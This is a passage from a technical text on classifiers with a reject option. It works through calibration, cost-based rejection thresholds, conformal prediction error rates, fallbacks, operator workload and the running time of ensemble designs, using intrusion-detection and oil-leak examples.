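Chow's rule requires the true probability of error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the problem of when to reject is solved if the true class probabilities are known. In practice, engineers estimate these probabilities by calibration. For example, they collect known inputs to which the classifier gave a confidence of 0.9, and replace 0.9 with the fraction it labeled correctly.

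Calibration lets several classifiers share one loss-based threshold. The alternative is a separate threshold for each, such as the confidence below which 1 percent of its known inputs fall. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that the two methods worked equally well for different groups of outputs from one model. With each error counted as a loss of 1, answering every item gave an average loss of 0.306. Compared with a single threshold on the original scores, a single threshold on recalibrated scores reduced the average loss by up to 0.028, as did separate thresholds for each group.

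The methods agree because recalibration changes the scores within a group but not their order. For the same reason, it cannot separate unknown inputs from known ones. If a forest gives an oil leak and an ordinary record the same confidence, they still have the same confidence after recalibration.

For example, suppose that 0.2 percent of the known inputs with the highest confidence have wrong labels. The expected cost of accepting such an input is 0.2, far below 5. If a new failure gets the same confidence and the label is wrong 99 percent of the time, accepting it costs 99. Let v be the unknown share of the inputs at this confidence. The true chance of error is

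0.002(1 − v) + 0.99v,

which exceeds 0.05 only if v is above about 4.9 percent. Nobody can read v from the known data. Even if it were above this limit, the rule would reject all the inputs at this confidence, including the known ones.

*Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024) constructs an idealised distribution of inputs on which the model performs well and rejects inputs that are much rarer in it than in the real data. In the simplest version, the ratio of the idealised distribution to the real one is proportional to exp(−L(x)/λ), where L(x) is the expected loss on the input x and λ is a constant. A threshold on the ratio is therefore a threshold on the expected loss, so the method still requires an estimate of that loss.

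An input check supplies information that the confidence lacks, and the architecture of Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues accordingly includes unknown detection as well as calibration and cost-based thresholds. Whether a veto by the check pays still depends on π. Let p_u be the chance that a rejected unknown input would have had a wrong label. If we ignore the errors on known inputs that the check also prevents, the veto pays when

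π·φ_u·p_u·C_e > [π·φ_u + (1 − π)·φ_k]·C_r.

On the network data, Extra Trees had a φ_u of 0.83 and a φ_k of about 0.07. If an error costs 100 and a rejection costs 5, the veto lowers the total cost only when at least about 1 input in 226 is unknown, even with p_u = 1. If only 1 in 1,000 is unknown, then among a million inputs the veto prevents 830 errors, which saves 83,000, but makes about 70,800 rejections, which cost 354,000.

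With φ_k at 0.01, the veto would become worthwhile at a much lower rate of unknown inputs, about 1 in 1,600. Raising the cost of an error to 10,000 would also lower the threshold, to about 1 in 24,000 even with the original check. The case for restoring rejection is therefore strongest where errors are very costly or the check raises few false alarms, and it may not hold where neither is true.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

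Conformal prediction with a reject option does not need correct class probabilities, so it seems to avoid the need for calibration. The user chooses δ, the probability that the set of labels misses the true one. However, δ is not the error rate among accepted single labels, which is what the user mostly wants to know.

An empty set always misses the true label and a set with both labels never does. The share of inputs that get a wrong single label is therefore δ minus the share of empty sets. Dividing by the share of inputs accepted gives

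error rate among accepted labels = (δ − P(empty)) / P(one label).

Suppose δ is 0.05. If 2 percent of the sets are empty and 78 percent contain one label, 3.8 percent of the accepted labels are wrong. If no sets are empty and only half contain one label, 10 percent of the accepted labels are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used incorrect versions of this rate. They add that for a system calibrated once on a fixed dataset, the limit on the error rate holds only with a chosen probability.

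Because a new class breaks the assumption of exchangeability, neither δ nor the formula limits the errors on it.

A stricter δ can make the system accept an input it previously rejected as novel. In the earlier example, the system rejected an input with p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 as novel at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.015, the label with the p-value of 0.02 passes, so the system accepts the input. At δ = 0.005, both labels pass, and the system rejects the input as ambiguous. An engineer who wants novelty rejection should therefore set a separate minimum for the larger p-value and keep that minimum fixed when lowering δ to reduce errors.

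### When the system cannot stop

A serious objection to restoring rejection is that rejecting an input can itself be dangerous. An aircraft cannot stop when a prediction is missing, so it needs a substitute, such as another sensor, a simpler method or the last reliable value. The system may also be able to pass on the label with a warning, so that other components can give it less weight.

The cost rule can account for the danger through C_r. If the rule assigns 100 to an error and 60 to continuing without a label, a calibrated two-label classifier should never reject, because its better label is wrong at most half the time. But when an input belongs to a new class, neither label is right, so the chance of error is 1 and rejecting is better whenever the fallback is less harmful than a wrong label. If there is no such fallback, the objection is right, and the engineers must build one before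 rejection can help.

Even where stopping is safe, frequent rejections can make a system useless. Suppose a railway controller stops a component that gives no answer for three cycles in a row. If the component rejects 22.3 percent of its inputs independently, it will stop after about 115 cycles on average. At a rejection rate of 1 percent, it will last about a million cycles on average. In practice, successive inputs are similar, so rejections will probably cluster and the component will stop sooner.

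Rejections also take up people's time, which is limited. If a detector processes 10,000 connections an hour and rejects 22.3 percent, somebody has to examine 2,230 of them. At one minute each, this would keep 37 people busy, and they would spend more than half of their time checking labels that were right. They may well stop paying attention. If they act on only 30 percent of the rejections, a check with a φ_u of 0.83 protects against only 25 percent of the unknown inputs. A weaker check with a φ_u of 0.60 would protect against 54 percent if it raised so few false alarms that people acted on 90 percent of its rejections.

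These response rates are invented, but they show that the check with the highest φ_u may not be the safest. The best reply to the objection is to limit φ_k to what the staff can handle and automate the response to routine rejections. Reporting novelty separately from ambiguity would also help, since staff may otherwise overlook a few unknown inputs among many ambiguous ones.

### Running time

A rejection is also useless if it comes too late, for instance after a car can no longer brake in time. A confidence check adds almost no delay, but combinations can add a lot. Khokhar and colleagues describe these delays but don't measure them. If a stack's four members took 10, 20, 30 and 40 milliseconds and its second level took another 5, the total would be 45 milliseconds with the members running in parallel, or 105 with them running one after another.

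| Design | Time to an answer or a rejection |
|---|---|
| Recovery block, first member answers | 10 ms |
| Recovery block, all members run | 100 ms |
| Vote, members in parallel | 40 ms |
| Stack, members in parallel | 45 ms |

A stack is always slower than its slowest member because the second level cannot start until all members have finished. A recovery block is usually faster, and Khokhar and colleagues recommend putting fast members first. In the tabular RB2, the second member runs on 35 percent of the test inputs, the third and fourth on about 12 percent, and the fifth on 11 percent, so the block runs about 1.7 of its five members per input on average.

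Unknown inputs usually take longer than that average. RB1 can reject an input only after running all four of its members, so it needed its maximum time for at least 98 percent of the oil leaks. An engineer whose system has to respond by a deadline should plan for this maximum.

RB1 could avoid most of this delay. It rejects exactly when both its input checks do, so it could run those two checks first and reject an input without running any of its four main classifiers. Known inputs would then take slightly longer, since both checks would have to run on every input. A veto placed before a vote or a stack saves time on rejected inputs in the same way. If the veto runs in parallel with the members instead, it adds delay only if it is slower than they are.
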